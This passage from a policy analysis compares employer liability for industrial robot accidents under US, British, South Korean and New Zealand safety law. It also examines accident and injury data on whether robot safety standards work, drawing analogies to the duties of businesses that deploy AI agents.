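**Communication.** An employer needs training records showing who learned the rule and when. Donghee submitted hardly any evidence that it had trained Park. Missing records can themselves hurt the employer's case, because the employer is the party that would have them. In Riverdale, Calhoun relied on an earlier case about first-aid training. Employees in that case testified that their company had not trained them, the company offered no records to rebut them, and the commissioners ruled against it.

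To show monitoring under the misconduct defence, an employer needs evidence that someone looked for violations, such as inspection reports, audits or completed checklists. Donghee offered almost none. At Mayflower, employees testified that supervisors did not regularly check the stands. Riverdale had a good checklist for testing whether employees could lock out a machine properly, but its maintenance supervisor testified that nobody had tested him in his nine years at the company. A production lead admitted that he sometimes skipped lockout because "you're not being watched all the time". If Riverdale had needed the misconduct defence, this evidence would have weakened that defence.

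Disciplinary records are the main proof that an employer enforces its safety rules. Calhoun accepted the warnings that Donghee gave Park as some evidence of enforcement, even though they came after the accident. Earlier warnings would be more convincing, since any company can discipline someone once an inspection is likely. Testimony can also help. Riverdale's production lead said he never used his foot in front of the supervisor because he was afraid of being written up, which suggests that employees took enforcement seriously.

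A robot death in Alabama shows that a written safety procedure is of little use unless it is enforced. According to OSHA's *Administrative law judge affirms citations; Alabama automotive parts supplier to pay $1.3M* (2023), a machine operator and three co-workers at Joon LLC entered a robot cell in June 2016 to clear a sensor fault, and a machine crushed the operator. Safety News Alert, a trade publication, identified her as Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old contract worker. It reported that Joon had lockout procedures, but OSHA found that supervisors did not enforce them. Joon pleaded guilty in a criminal case over her death, and in 2023 a judge upheld OSHA's citations.

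### The 2018 robot-cell death

The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, summarises an OSHA accident report from 29 March 2018. A 63-year-old employee went into a robot cell to adjust a sensor, then told the operator to restart the equipment so he could check the repair. He watched the cell's three robots complete two cycles. During the third, he stepped into one robot's area. The robot came down on his head and pushed it onto a fixture, where a probe pierced his skull.

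The entry does not name the employer or record any citation, but the elements above show what a case would have turned on.

The lockout standard probably applied, because adjusting a sensor and testing the adjustment are both servicing. The employer might have argued that the standard covers only unexpected start-ups, and that this man had asked for the restart himself. In Riverdale, Calhoun observed that the men did not face an unexpected start-up because the line was already running, but in Donghee she applied the standard to a manager who had gone in specifically to watch a machine run. Donghee is closer to this case, because the manager was also investigating an equipment fault.

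It would then matter where the man stood during the first two cycles. If he was already inside the cell, the operator should not have restarted the robots in automatic mode. OSHA's guide for inspectors recommends manual mode for any maintenance that must be done inside the cell with the power on. If he was outside, OSHA would ask how he got in without stopping the robot. A missing or broken guard would support a guarding citation, because a mechanic who has just fixed something is quite likely to step closer for a better look. If he deliberately bypassed a working guard, the employer could rely on Riverdale.

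The main dispute would probably be over the employer's knowledge. The robot operator knew about the restart but may not have been a supervisor, so OSHA would want to know how employees at the plant normally tested repairs. If they often stood inside a running cell, a diligent supervisor could have found out. If the man who died was a supervisor, the Fifth Circuit's rule would make knowledge harder for OSHA to prove in the states where it applies.

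To use the misconduct defence, the employer would need a rule about testing after repairs, because a general instruction to lock out machines does not cover work that requires the power to be on. It would also need proof that it had trained the employee in the rule, monitored such tests and disciplined workers who broke it. With all this and a working guard, it could have avoided a penalty even though a robot had killed him.

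### A demanding duty that still depends on fault

Under these rules, an employer must plan for workers' carelessness and cannot defeat a citation simply by pointing to a worker's mistake. It may be liable before anyone is hurt. Liability is not strict, however, because OSHA must prove that the employer knew or could have known of the violation, and a well-run safety programme is a defence. Standards like the one in Mayflower come closest to an absolute duty because OSHA does not have to prove a separate hazard, but it must still prove knowledge.

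American safety regulation is therefore a better precedent for making deployers prevent the AI agent errors they know about or could discover than for making them pay for every error.

Employers and courts still dispute how demanding the duty should be. Mayflower and Donghee both argued that OSHA should have to prove a more concrete danger to workers, and both lost. The Fifth Circuit's rule on supervisors has done more to limit employers' liability.

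Penalties depend on the gravity of the violation and the employer's size, good faith and history of violations. In 2015 the maximum was $7,000 for a serious violation and $70,000 for a wilful or repeated one. The Department of Labor has since adjusted these for inflation, to $16,550 and $165,514 in January 2025. Wilfully violating a standard is also a crime if the violation causes a death, and a first conviction carries up to six months in prison.

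## Employer duties with fewer excuses outside the United States

An American employer can defeat a citation if OSHA fails to show that the employer knew, or could have known, of the danger. British prosecutors do not have to prove knowledge. Once they show that the employer's work exposed someone to a real risk, the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Prosecutors in South Korea and New Zealand have to prove more than in Britain, although a South Korean chief executive can go to prison for failing to run a proper safety system.

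### The British duties and who has to prove what

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 gives British employers two general duties, each of which applies so far as is reasonably practicable. Section 2 requires an employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of its employees. Section 3 requires it to run its business without exposing anyone else to risks to their health or safety. Breaking either duty is a crime, even if nobody gets hurt.

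Section 3 protects contractors' workers, customers and passers-by. Prosecutors relied on it in two cases whose judgments are in the National Archives. In one, a passenger lost the skin of her finger while riding in a buggy at Gatwick Airport. In the other, the defendant was a small company that had fitted the electrical parts of a pair of powered gates, a role close to a robot integrator's.

The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a death in a mine. An employer may leave out a precaution only if the money, time and trouble it requires would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. In the Michigan die-casting cell, closing the gaps beside the rails would have cost little and the risk was death, so a British court would almost certainly have expected the company to close them.

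Under *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, Section 40* (1974), an accused employer must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more "than was in fact done". The employer need only prove this on the balance of probabilities, whereas the prosecution must prove its part of the case beyond reasonable doubt.

### Why the House of Lords accepted a reversed burden

The leading case is *R v Chargot* (2008). In January 2003 Shaun Riley died on a construction project when the dumper truck he was driving tipped over. He was not wearing a seat belt. According to *R v Chargot*, an account of the case by the law firm CMS, nobody had given him training or a helmet, and there were no risk assessments. A jury convicted two companies and a director.

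The companies argued that prosecutors should have to identify what each of them had done wrong. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, disagreed. Sections 2 and 3 describe a result, people's safety, rather than a list of steps. According to LCCSA's summary of the ruling, *R v Chargot Ltd* (2008), the prosecution only has to prove that the employer did not achieve that result, and does not have to establish what caused the accident.

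An employer's liability in Britain has limits. The risk must be real, not trivial or fanciful, and prosecutors have to tell the employer enough about their case for it to prepare a defence. Nor can an employer reasonably be expected to guard against a danger that nobody could have predicted. Ignorance can therefore still help an employer, but the employer has to prove that its ignorance was reasonable.

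Making a defendant prove its innocence needs some justification. The criminal law blog post *Don't mention rights* (2008) quotes Lord Hope's main judgment, which relied on an earlier ruling that no rule of thumb can settle whether a reversed burden is fair. Courts have to look at the particular offence. The Court of Appeal had already done this for section 40 in *Davies* (2002), which apparently settled a conflict between lower courts, according to CMS's *Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and the reverse burden*. Employers choose to do the work that creates the risk, and they know better than any prosecutor what precautions they considered and what those would have cost. People who want to reverse the burden of proof for AI make a similar argument about access to evidence.

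In *Davies*, the court also relied on the offence not carrying a prison sentence. This part of the reasoning is now weaker, because a 2008 Act made imprisonment possible for individuals. The Act came too late to affect the director in *Chargot*, who had to pay a £75,000 fine and £100,000 in costs. Directors are personally liable if they agreed to the company's offence, deliberately ignored it or let it happen through neglect.

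### A robot prosecution after a worker's mistake

On 6 May 2008 Michael Brewer was trying to repair an industrial robot at Dura Automotive, a car parts company in Birmingham. He wanted to watch its operating cycle but could not see through the solid guard around it. So he watched from inside the guard while the robot was running, and it struck him in the throat. The blow damaged his voice box and almost paralysed him down one side.

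Dura's procedure required workers to put the robot in manual mode before going in, so Brewer broke a rule. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, prosecuted the company anyway, for breaching section 2 and for an inadequate risk assessment. HRreview's *Firm fined after robot injures worker* reported that the court fined Dura £30,000 and ordered it to pay £20,000 in costs.

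Investigators found that watching from inside the guard had become common practice and that supervisors and managers also broke the procedures. The procedure was also badly designed, since it gave workers no way to see the full cycle from outside. After the accident, Dura put large viewing panels in the guard so that repair workers could see the cycle without going inside. It is hard to argue that installing these panels earlier was not reasonably practicable.

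In the similar *Donghee* case in Alabama, OSHA had to prove that the company knew about the manager's entry. In Britain, the bad habits at Dura were strong evidence against the company, but the prosecution could have made its initial case without them.

In a 2006 case against HTM, a traffic management company, the Court of Appeal ruled that a British employer can use evidence of a worker's disobedience to defend itself. Many lawyers had thought such evidence was useless because regulations from 1999 bar an employer from using an employee's act or default as a defence. According to CMS's *Health and Safety at Work Act*, employers can still argue that they did all that was reasonably practicable by providing safe systems of work, training and instructions. This resembles the American employee misconduct defence, but a British employer must also show that no further precaution was reasonably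 practicable.

### Stricter rules for dangerous machine parts

Regulation 11 of the Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998 is stricter than sections 2 and 3. It requires employers to take effective measures to prevent access to dangerous parts of machinery or to stop those parts before anyone reaches them. The employer must use fixed guards as far as practicable, then other guards or protective devices, then aids such as push-sticks that keep hands away. It must also provide any necessary training and supervision, but training cannot replace a practicable guard.

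"Practicable" without "reasonably" means roughly what is feasible with current knowledge, so an employer cannot leave out a guard just because it costs too much for the risk. Under section 40, which also applies here, an employer that says a guard was impracticable must prove it.

A 2026 case shows that a worker's own conduct may do little to excuse the employer. Curtis New, a forklift supervisor at the fish processing company Pelagia Shetland, went to clear a blockage in a machine that stacks goods on pallets. The interlocked gate was hard to open because a forklift had hit it months earlier. He instead removed a loose fence panel, walked along the stopped conveyor and triggered a sensor that restarted the machine. It broke eight of his ribs and fractured his pelvis in five places.

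New and another senior employee had been using this shortcut to clear frequent blockages. The company pleaded guilty to breaching Regulation 11, and a Scottish court fined it £420,000 and added a £31,500 surcharge, according to HSE's *Six-figure fine for fish processing company after supervisor suffered life-threatening injuries* (2026). An American employer might have argued that a supervisor's knowledge of his own violation did not count as the company's. That question does not arise under Regulation 11, because the offence depends on the state of the guarding.

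Fines vary a great deal. HSE's *Baked goods company fined £333,333 after worker suffers broken arm* (2026) reports another guilty plea under Regulation 11. But a Norfolk maker of animal bedding paid only about $26,000 after a worker clearing a jam opened an access door with no interlock and partially severed two fingers, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Company Fined After Poorly Guarded Planer Partially Severs Worker's Fingers* (2026). The amounts differ partly because courts in England and Wales have based these fines largely on a company's turnover since 2016.

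### Stark and the duty that Parliament removed

Until 2013, injured workers could also sue for damages when an employer broke certain safety regulations, and under some of those regulations the employer was liable even if it had taken reasonable care.

The best-known example is *Stark v Post Office* (2000). Part of the front brake snapped on a delivery bicycle that the Post Office had supplied, locking the wheel and throwing the postman over the handlebars. His negligence claim failed because no reasonable inspection would have found the metal fatigue or manufacturing defect that had weakened the brake. But the work equipment regulations then in force required employers to ensure that equipment was "in efficient working order and in good repair". The Court of Appeal held that this duty was absolute, so the brake's failure was enough to make the Post Office liable.

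Because the law let the worker sue for breach of this absolute duty, it worked like strict liability for defective equipment.

Under section 69 of the UK's Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013, workers can no longer sue for breach of a safety regulation unless the government specifically allows it. They have to prove negligence instead. The change applies to breaches from 1 October 2013. The regulations remain in force, and the Health and Safety Executive can still prosecute employers that break them.

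The government thought it unfair to make employers pay for accidents they could not have prevented. It also argued that fear of being sued drove businesses to take excessive precautions and produce needless paperwork. It started from a 2011 review of safety law by Ragnar Löfstedt, a professor of risk management at King's College London, who had criticised strict duties like the one in *Stark*.

But Löfstedt had recommended something narrower, that the government review the strict duties and either qualify them or stop workers suing over them. Section 69 also covered regulations that already allowed for reasonable care. He later said that the government had gone further than he expected and should watch for unintended effects. Trade unions and claimants' lawyers objected more strongly. They could point out that the postman was as blameless as the Post Office, and that employers have to carry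 insurance for such claims anyway. Workers would now have to prove carelessness with evidence held mostly by the employer. Critics also feared weaker enforcement, since HSE inspectors visit only a small share of workplaces each year and private claims had added to the pressure on employers.

The unfairness argument is persuasive if damages are meant to punish, but much weaker if they are meant to determine who bears a loss that neither the injured employee nor the insured business could have avoided.

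In practice the change has been smaller than either side suggested. In *Cockerill v CXK Ltd* (2018), the High Court said that Parliament had made a real change but that the regulations could still help show what a careful employer would do. The Employer's Liability (Defective Equipment) Act 1969 also still makes an employer liable to its employee when equipment fails through someone else's fault, such as the manufacturer's. A postman who had the same accident today could recover damages if the brake maker had been careless, but probably not if nobody was at fault.

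The change's effect on safety is unclear. British workplaces recorded about 110 to 150 worker deaths a year from 2013 to 2025, with no obvious jump after the change. Death counts are weak evidence, because most of the claims were about non-fatal injuries. The number of claims is not much better, because other reforms in 2013 changed how claimants pay their lawyers.

### South Korea's law on executives

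South Korea's *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* (KLRI, 2021) provides for punishing business owners and "responsible managing officers", usually chief executives, as well as companies. The Act took effect in January 2022 for businesses with at least 50 workers, and in January 2024 for those with at least five.

It requires these executives to set up a safety management system with enough staff and money, prevent accidents from recurring, and make sure the business follows safety law. If a breach leads to a death, the executive faces at least a year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won (roughly $700,000), and the company can be fined up to 5 billion won. Victims can also claim up to five times their loss if the breach was intentional or grossly negligent.

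The duties extend to contractors' workers where the business controls the workplace. This matters in the case of a contractor's worker in his 40s at a factory run by Ottogi SF, an affiliate of the food company Ottogi. Seol (2026), in *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망* ("Robot restarted with worker still inside"), reported that on 21 September 2026 workers were testing how a robot stacked export goods on pallets when it developed a fault. They stopped it, dealt with the problem and were told to leave the area. The man stayed to tidy products on a pallet. Nobody noticed him before the robot restarted, and it crushed his upper body. He died four days later.

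He may have been wrong to stay inside, but telling people to leave is a poor safeguard if nobody checks that they have left. A proper lockout would have prevented the restart, because his own lock would have stayed on the power supply until he came out. When Seol's report appeared on 28 September, police were investigating whether the company had been careless, and the labour ministry planned to check for breaches of the Act.

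The missing headcount alone would not be enough to convict an executive. Prosecutors would have to prove that the executive had failed in one of the management duties and that this failure led to the death. Courts treat the offence as intentional, so an executive can argue that he did not know the safety system was inadequate. When investigators began work on the first case under the Act, a collapse that killed three people at a Sampyo Industry site, Asia Business Daily's *Sampyo Industry's 'Serious Accident Act Application' Controversy* reported that causation would be hard to prove.

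An employer can successfully defend itself by arguing that it met its duties. In *중대재해형사사건에서 A공공기관을 변호하여 불기소처분 도출*, the law firm Hwawoo describes how it defended a public body after a freight wagon struck and killed a worker. The firm argued that the body had met its duties and that no failure to prevent a recurrence had caused the death, and prosecutors dropped the case.

Other defendants have been less successful in court. In December 2023, Korea's Supreme Court upheld a one-year prison sentence for the head of Hankuk Steel over the death of a contractor's worker. In January 2026, the Supreme Court of Korea (2026) rejected the argument that the Act did not apply because the factory where an accident happened had fewer than 50 regular workers.

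Deaths have fallen since the Act, but the pattern gives little reason to credit it. The labour ministry counted 683 deaths in the accidents it investigated in 2021, and 589 in 2024. At larger workplaces, which the Act covered from the start, deaths barely changed, from 248 to 250. The fall was at smaller workplaces, where deaths dropped from 435 to 339 even though the Act did not cover any of them until 2024.

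This comparison is rough because construction activity changed over the period and a single disaster can distort a year's total. A fire at the battery maker Aricell killed 23 people in June 2024, and Panyawanich notes in *การจัดการกับอุบัติเหตุร้ายแรงในที่ทำงานของเกาหลีใต้* that deaths rose in the first half of that year. Still, if the threat of prison had quickly made large employers much safer, the figures should show some sign of it.

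The Act may also fail to prevent accidents like the one at Ottogi SF because its duties fall on executives, who are far from the factory floor. Lee (2021) reported in *중대재해처벌법에 대한 이해②* that 201 people died after being caught in machinery at Korean manufacturers from 2018 to 2020, 132 of them while doing maintenance or repairs. Executives can pay for locks and training, but someone still has to use the locks each time a machine stops.

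### Scott Technology, both builder and employer

Scott Technology, a New Zealand company, designs and builds automated machinery. Michael Sherry, a 32-year-old employee, died at its Dunedin site on 24 April 2025 during work on a meat-processing machine. Indian Weekender's *WorkSafe charges Dunedin automation company after worker's death* (2026) describes the job as pre-commissioning, the checks and adjustments made before a machine goes into regular use.

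The regulator, WorkSafe, charged the company with failing to ensure its workers' safety so far as was reasonably practicable. The maximum fine is NZ$1.5 million, according to 1News' *Charge laid after man dies at Dunedin robotics factory* (2026). Scott pleaded guilty in September 2026. Indian Weekender's *Dunedin company admits safety breach after father of two killed at work* (2026) reported that the machine had crushed Sherry while he was working inside it.

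In most robot accidents, the maker and the employer can blame each other, citing the employer's procedures or the maker's design. Scott could not, because it controlled both the machine and the work. A developer that tests its own AI agent inside its own business is in the same position and, like Scott, may be running the system before all the safeguards are in place.

New Zealand uses the same phrase as Britain, "reasonably practicable", but the prosecution must prove that the company failed to meet that standard. This is not always difficult. In a case about a man who died in an unguarded waste shredder, a court found that the employer should have installed a fence with an interlocked gate, which would have cost less than NZ$20,000. The judge called the omission a "serious and elementary breach", according to WorkSafe's *preventable death triggers call for action on industrial machine safety*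 (2026).

A guard that workers can get around may not be enough either. WorkSafe's *Court Summary* of a case against Hellers, a food company, describes workers who used a stepladder to clean a mincer without opening its interlocked guard. The company knew about the practice before one of the workers caught four fingers in the machine.

### Ranking the duties

The table starts with the duty that leaves an employer the least to argue.

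| Rank | Duty | What the employer may still plead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Britain: the equipment duty in *Stark*, for damages claims before October 2013 | The equipment was in good repair, or its condition did not cause the injury. A worker's carelessness could reduce the damages. |
| 2 | Britain: Regulation 11 | It guarded the machine as far as practicable. The employer must prove this. |
| 3 | Britain: sections 2 and 3 | It did everything reasonably practicable, including training and supervising a worker who broke the rules. The employer must prove this. |
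| 4 | New Zealand: the 2015 Act | The prosecution has not proved that a reasonably practicable precaution was missing. |
| 5 | United States: OSHA citations | It did not know of the violation and could not have discovered it, or the worker's misconduct was unpreventable. |
| 6 | South Korea: the 2021 Act | The executive met the management duties, did not intend to neglect them, or did not cause the death by neglecting them. |

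New Zealand and the United States are close in how hard it is to hold an employer liable. OSHA has to prove employer knowledge, but only on the balance of probabilities, while New Zealand's prosecutors must prove their whole case beyond reasonable doubt.

South Korea has the harshest penalties but comes last because imprisoning an executive requires proof of what that executive personally failed to do. A legislature that wants to leave deployers of AI agents with few excuses could therefore do more by changing who has to prove what than by raising the maximum penalty. But the British rules that reverse the burden of proof still excuse an employer that did everything it could, and only the duty in *Stark* made a careful employer compensate the injured person.

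## What accident data show about robot safety standards

If safety standards and employers' duties work, the number of injuries per robot in use should fall. American researchers have looked for robot accidents in three sets of records: a census of deaths at work, employers' reports of severe injuries, and workers' compensation claims. Because none of these had a reliable code for robots, the researchers searched short written descriptions of the accidents. Their counts suggest that robots have become safer, but they don't show that standards are the reason.

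### Deaths from 1992 to 2017

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics keeps a census of fatal injuries at work. The bureau usually confirms each death with at least two documents, such as a death certificate and an investigator's report. For *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) searched the census for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", then read every match to check that a robot had played a part in the death.

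Layne, a NIOSH researcher, confirmed 41 robot-related deaths in 26 years. The number was steady, with 19 in the first 13 years and 22 in the next 13. Stationary robots accounted for 34 of the deaths and mobile ones for the other seven. In 32 cases, the robot struck the person while moving under its own power.

At least 24 of the deaths (58.5%) happened during maintenance. Layne knew the type of maintenance in 17 of these cases, 12 of which involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. The share of deaths in which maintenance was mentioned rose from 42.1% (8 of 19) in the first half of the period to 72.7% (16 of 22) in the second.

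Better guarding during normal production, such as fences, could explain that rise. If the descriptions were complete, deaths outside maintenance fell from 11 to 6. But the descriptions also became more detailed, partly because BLS allowed much more space for them from 2011. Only 10 of the 19 earlier descriptions included the type of robot, compared with 20 of the 22 later ones. Dividing the maintenance deaths by 10 and 20 instead gives 80% in both halves. This correction is crude, because a description can include maintenance but not the type of robot, but it shows that better record-keeping could explain the whole rise.

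Layne treated his percentages as minimums. He also thought he had missed some deaths because his search did not include words such as "manipulator".

### Why an earlier federal count gave 61

When it opened a robotics research centre in October 2017, NIOSH (2017) announced that its researchers had identified 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015. The announcement gave no method. *Robotics Research and Applications for Occupational Safety and Health*, a NIOSH presentation (Cheng, 2019), stated only that the 61 deaths were "identified using keywords" and involved traditional robots, meaning fixed or caged ones. Layne covered two more years and found 20 fewer deaths. By 2023 NIOSH had switched to this lower figure, and *Robotics research in other industries* (Carr, 2023) used it to make the same point as Cheng, that traditional robots have a good safety record.

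The most likely explanation for the drop is that Layne read the matches and threw out the false ones. For example, he rejected deaths where the description mentioned a robot only as part of the person's usual job. A narrower definition of a robot cannot explain the drop, because he counted mobile robots as well as traditional ones.

A keyword search of OSHA's accident reports can return deaths that robots did not cause. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for "Robot" include five deaths between September 2022 and February 2024. One of the five people died of natural causes. Another died while lubricating machine rollers, and it is unclear whether a robot was involved.

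Cheng pointed out that the 61 deaths were less than 1% of the roughly 190,000 workplace deaths in the same years. The share is about 0.03%, but it is not very informative because most Americans never work near a robot. Comparing the deaths with the number of robots is more useful.

### Severe injuries and compensation claims

Since 2015, employers under federal OSHA have had to report any work injury that leads to an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) found 77 robot accidents in these reports from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of the accidents and 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused 23 accidents and 27 injuries, mainly broken legs and feet.

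These reports are useful for deciding what to guard against. Sanders and colleagues recommended guards and sensors that can detect a single hand or foot, not just a whole person. But the reports start too late to show whether robots became safer after the main standards appeared. They also leave out employers in states that run their own safety programmes, including Michigan.

The longest series on non-fatal injuries comes from Ohio, where a state fund provides compensation insurance for about two-thirds of workers. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, searched the fund's claims with a longer list of keywords than Layne's and found 2,399 matches. Three reviewers read each match, and the team accepted 1,076 as robot-related.

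Most of these injuries were minor. In 85% of the claims the worker missed a week or less, and the median cost was $532. Six claims for permanent total disability made up about half of the $8.3 million total cost. The claims also cover more than robots hitting people. About a fifth were strains, for example from lifting robot parts or loading a machine, and about a tenth were falls, slips and trips. In 202 claims the robot had no power at the time.

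Claims fell by 51% over the two decades. Claims involving at least eight days off work fell by 61% and minor claims by 48%, so the drop is unlikely to be due only to workers reporting fewer small injuries. Suresh and colleagues noted that new robot standards came out during these years, "perhaps providing evidence of their effectiveness". Jeff Burnstein, president of the trade association that developed the American standard, told Business Insurance that industrial robots have been safe partly because employers follow the voluntary standards.

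### Did standards cause the fall in Ohio?

The timing of a fall in accidents is weak evidence that safety standards caused it. The first American robot standard dates from 1986, a major new edition followed in 1999, and further standards came out in 2006, 2011, 2012 and 2016. Almost any fall between 2001 and 2020 would therefore come after a new standard. Suresh and colleagues tested for a trend across the whole period, not for a change after any particular standard.

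Companies mostly apply a new edition of a safety standard to new robot cells, and a robot often stays in service for 12 to 15 years, so any resulting drop in accidents would be gradual. Many other causes would also produce a gradual decline, which makes the standard's effect hard to identify.

The yearly numbers were erratic, ranging from 29 to 90. In manufacturing, claims fell by 66%, from 68 in 2001 to 23 in 2020. But this compares only the first and last years, and the pandemic closed many car plants for weeks in 2020.

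Other things were also changing in Ohio's factories, so the fairest comparison would be with all claims to the same fund. Suresh and colleagues did not make that comparison. National injury rates and Ohio's job numbers, both from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, are a rough substitute.

| Measure | Change from 2001 to 2020 |
|---|---|
| Ohio robot claims, all industries | Down 51% |
| Ohio robot claims, manufacturing | Down 66% |
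| Ohio manufacturing jobs | Down about 30% |
| Injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers, US manufacturing | Down about 60%, from about 8 to about 3 |

If Ohio's factories followed the national trend, job losses and a lower injury rate together cut manufacturing injuries of all kinds by roughly 70%. Robot claims in manufacturing fell by about the same amount. If robot standards had prevented injuries beyond those prevented by general safety improvements, robot injuries should have fallen faster than other factory injuries, and there is no sign that they did. The comparison is approximate, partly because OSHA changed its rules for recording injuries in 2002.

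The United States had roughly three times as many industrial robots in 2020 as in 2001. If Ohio's numbers grew at anything like that pace, claims per robot fell much more steeply than claims per worker. Standards could be part of the reason, as could more reliable robots, which jam less often, or fewer people on plant floors. Suresh and colleagues had no count of Ohio's robots, and they could not calculate claims per worker because the fund lacked reliable employee numbers for some employers.

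The fund also doesn't cover many of the largest robot users, since very large employers tend to insure themselves. Factories' growing use of temporary workers could also distort the figures, because those workers' claims count under services instead of manufacturing. But even if every service-sector claim came from a factory, the total would still have fallen by 58%, from 74 to 31.

A better test would check whether injuries fell most where the standards require the most, such as in fenced cells. The claim descriptions are only one to three sentences long and don't give enough detail for that. For 55% of claims, the reviewers could not tell whether the robot was in a cage. They classed 76% of claims as "collaborative", although robots built to share a workspace with people were rare for much of the period. Many of these claims probably involved ordinary robots with somebody working close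 by.

### Deaths per robot

Layne's death count stayed steady while the number of robots grew, so deaths per robot fell. Calculating this rate requires the number of robots in use in the United States, called the stock, at three points in time.

UNECE's *Worldwide investment in industrial robots up 17% in 2004* (2005), a United Nations press release, lists 121,937 robots in North America at the end of 2004. Subtracting 4,517 in Canada and 2,137 in Mexico leaves about 115,000 in the United States.

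The figure for the start of 1992 is less certain. According to UNECE, North America had 13% as many robots as Japan in 1994. *UN World Robot Statistics 1999* (2000) lists just over 410,000 robots in Japan in 1998, and there were probably somewhat fewer in 1994. That implies around 50,000 robots in North America in 1994, so 45,000 is a reasonable guess for the United States two years earlier.

The stock of robots then grew faster. According to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), yearly shipments to American buyers reached 22,414 in 2012, about twice the 1998 number. The IFR's estimate of the stock at the end of 2017 was about 260,000 robots.

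A robot-year is one robot in use for a year. Taking the midpoint of each period as its average and multiplying by 13 years gives the number of robot-years.

| | 1992–2004 | 2005–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 19 | 22 |
| Robots in use, start to end | 45,000 to 115,000 | 115,000 to 260,000 |
| Average number in use | 80,000 | 187,500 |
| Robot-years | 1.04 million | 2.44 million |
| Deaths per million robot-years | 18 | 9 |

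The death rate per robot halved. In the later period, there was about one death a year for every 110,000 robots.

This result depends little on which robot count is right. Assembly Magazine reported an industry estimate of 144,000 American robots in 2004, a quarter more than UNECE's. One possible reason for the gap is that UNECE assumed robots last 12 years, although its pilot study suggested they might last 15. Using the industry figure for 2004 changes the rates to about 15 and 8.

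Chance matters more because there were so few deaths. Even if the robot counts were exact, the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to about 70%. If Layne's search missed more deaths in the earlier period, when descriptions were shorter, the true fall was larger than calculated.

The death counts and robot counts also cover different machines. Brookings' *Keeping workers safe in the automation revolution* quotes IFR's definition of an industrial robot as a programmable "manipulator" that moves in three or more axes, which in practice usually means an arm. Driverless forklifts do not fit that definition, but Layne included deaths they caused.

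A typical American robot was therefore probably less likely to kill someone after 2004 than before, but the calculation cannot show why. Death rates in American manufacturing as a whole fell over the same years. The two periods also do not separate robots that followed a standard from robots that did not, because 2004 is just the middle of Layne's data and the first American standard was already six years old when those data begin. Most importantly, nobody knows how many hours people spent within reach of these robots. If each robot had half as many people near it, the death rate per robot could halve without any robot becoming safer to approach.

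### Robots that replace dangerous jobs

Economists have instead studied whether workplaces with more robots have fewer injuries of all kinds. Unlike the accident counts, their studies have comparison groups.

In *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (2022), Gihleb, Giuntella, Stella and Wang compared American local labour markets where robots spread quickly with ones where they spread slowly. They estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in an area's exposure to robots reduced annual injuries by about 1.2 per 100 workers. To rule out some local explanations, they used the spread of robots through the same industries in other countries, which conditions in one American town could not have affected.

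The researchers also followed individual workers in Germany. According to EHS Today's *Industrial Robots Can Reduce Injuries*, greater exposure to robots lowered the chance of having a disability by 5% and the chance of doing very physical work by 4%, both relative to the average. However, Carrier Management (2022) reported that mental health problems rose in American areas with more robots but not in Germany, where Giuntella said the law protects jobs better.

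Robot safety standards can explain very little of this fall in injuries. Ohio's fund covers millions of workers but received an average of 54 robot claims a year. Preventing all of those injuries would barely change the overall rate, so the reduction of 1.2 injuries per 100 workers must come almost entirely from something else. The likely explanation is that robots took over heavy and dangerous jobs. A robot that replaces someone feeding a press by hand prevents crushed fingers whether or not it has a proper fence. The fence protects the people who still have to go near the robot, but Gihleb and colleagues did not measure that protection.

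Robots can also make the remaining jobs worse. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) describes research by Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and colleagues on Amazon warehouses. Warehouses with robots had about 40% fewer severe injuries than traditional ones but about 77% more non-severe injuries. When robots bring the shelves to workers, people walk and climb less but repeat the same few movements faster. The university noted that counts of injuries causing lost workdays can leave out such harm. The Ohio search would probably miss much of it too, because a claim for a sore wrist might not mention a robot.

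Suresh and colleagues cite international research in which injuries in developing countries rose during the first years after robots arrived and fell later as safety regulation took effect. This comes closer to showing that regulation reduces injuries than anything in the American counts, but experience may also have contributed to the decline, since workers and managers would have been learning how to use the machines.

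A direct test of the standards would compare similar robots doing similar work under different rules. For example, a car maker might compare robot cells built just before and just after a new edition of R15.06, in the same plant and with the same maintenance staff. If the newer cells had fewer injuries per hour that people spent inside them, and the robots had not changed much, the standard would be a likely reason. Large employers could do this with their own records, but businesses that use AI agents do not yet have comparable data.

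### What "human error" leaves out

Layne and Suresh and colleagues classified accidents by what happened, such as a machine catching a worker, and did not record whether anyone made a mistake. Other researchers have tried to count mistakes, and they tend to find them in a high percentage of accidents.

The best-known figure on the causes of workplace accidents dates from 1931, long before industrial robots. Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance official, attributed 88% of accidents to workers' unsafe acts. He relied heavily on reports by supervisors, who generally blamed the worker without looking closely at other causes. Supervisors may have a reason to do this, because faulting a safety fence or the production schedule can implicate them or their bosses.

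*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* analysed 369 accidents that injured operators in South Korea, using official statistics and investigation reports from 2009 to 2019. The operator's psychological or personal traits were among the causes in about two-thirds of them. The researchers also examined three companies' risk assessments, found that none covered these traits, and recommended that future assessments include them.

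An accident usually has several causes, so human error and poor guarding could each contribute to two-thirds of accidents. Counting the accidents whose causes included human error therefore does not show how many the employer could have prevented.

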